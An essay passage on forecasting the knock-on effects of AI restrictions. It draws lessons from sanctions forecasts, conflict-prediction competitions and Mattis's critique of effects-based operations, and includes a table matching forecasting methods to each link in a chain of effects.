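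Laura Solanko, who forecasts Russia's economy at the Bank of Finland, explains the error in *Why did initial estimates get Russian economic performance so wrong?* Forecasters had expected lower oil prices, more countries joining the sanctions, and slower growth in Russian government spending. The last two were misjudgments of what governments would do. Solanko had thought it reasonable to assume that many of the countries condemning the invasion would eventually support sanctions. Forecasters could make a similar mistake about AI by assuming that politicians who give speeches about technological independence will pay for it.

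Conflict early warning has a mixed record. Hegre and colleagues report that in VIEWS's first competition, on changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a simple forecast of no change. Even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* is more hopeful, because some models did beat the simple forecast over a period of months, though it predicts a limit to how accurate they can become. PRIO reports that in February 2025 a basic model the organisers supplied for comparison led the rankings in the next competition, ahead of the entries from 13 research institutions.

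A forecast of no change would be hard to beat for AI restrictions too. Someone who predicted every month that the government would not suspend a leading model would nearly always be right, but would have been wrong in June 2026. Forecasters should therefore report what share of restrictions they foresaw as well as how often they were right overall.

The US military once tried to plan whole chains of effects, an approach called effects-based operations. Planners decided how they wanted an enemy to behave and worked out which actions would bring that about. General James Mattis ended its use at US Joint Forces Command in 2008. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argued that the approach required unattainable knowledge of an enemy who could think and adapt. He called it an illusion that planners could predict second- and third-order consequences. He still considered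 the approach useful for "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where planners can measure the effects.

Others thought Mattis had blamed the wrong thing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* argues that Joint Forces Command had itself added some of the methods he criticised, against the Air Force's wishes, and that supporters of ground forces saw effects-based operations (EBO) as a threat to their budgets. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) also blames the way commanders applied the concept. Mattis relied on experience, including Israel's poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006, and did not count correct and incorrect predictions, so his article cannot show how often such planning fails.

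His distinction is still useful for AI. A company can list every product that sends requests to a hosted model and work out which will fail if the model disappears, much as one can trace the effects of a broken power line. The reactions of customers and competitors are much less predictable, because these groups can choose among many responses.

Because AI models can be copied, the difference of degree becomes large enough to require another method. Every refinery that replaces a Western buyer needs its own shipments of Russian oil, so analysts can track substitution by counting tankers. But one published model can supply everyone who has enough computing power, so forecasters need to estimate when that model will appear and how many people can run it, rather than how quickly trade will shift.

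### Which method for which link

The table compares the methods for each type of link in a chain of effects. "Untested" means a method seems suitable but has no track record on that type of link. "Ideas only" means a method can reveal a possible effect but cannot show how likely it is. Measurement includes lists of dependent products, tests of models, trends and natural experiments.

| Link | Simulated interaction | Structured analogies | Scenarios and crisis games | Expert panels and markets | Measurement |
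|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few parties settle a dispute | Best tested | Tested, less accurate | Ideas only | Mixed record | No |
| One organisation decides alone | Probably adds little | Untested | Ideas only | Untested | No |
| Products fail when a model is withdrawn | No | No | Ideas only | Untested | Well suited |
| Users switch to another model | No | Small gain in a similar test | Ideas only | Larger gain in a similar test | Mostly afterwards |
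| A substitute appears | No | Untested | Ideas only | Untested | Rough guide for some months |
| Criminals do more harm | No | Untested | Ideas only | Poor in a related test | Abilities, not intentions |
| Investors react | No | Untested | Ideas only | Untested | Only afterwards |

The "similar test" is Nikolopoulos and colleagues' study of laptop subsidies and internet training, which did not involve AI. The "related test" is the laboratory trial in which forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

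A forecaster who follows a chain has to change methods along the way, and can easily lose information when doing so. Green and Armstrong cite research from 1982 which found that people treat their best guess about an early stage as if it were certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups act out a standoff over a suspended model. In seven groups the government lifts the suspension within a month, and in three it stays in force for a year. A panel of experts then estimates that 10 per cent of customers would leave for good after a short suspension and 50 per cent after a long one. The expected loss is

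(0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 50) = 22 per cent

A forecaster who reported only the most common result would have told the panel to assume a short suspension and expected a loss of 10 per cent. The 22 per cent figure is rough, because Green tested whether simulated decisions were correct, not whether an outcome reached by seven groups in ten happens 70 per cent of the time.

The next link might be whether criminals benefit from the open-weight models these customers help pay for. No method in the table has a good record on that question. The forecaster could describe the possibility and say what evidence would make it more likely, but any precise probability would be little more than a guess.
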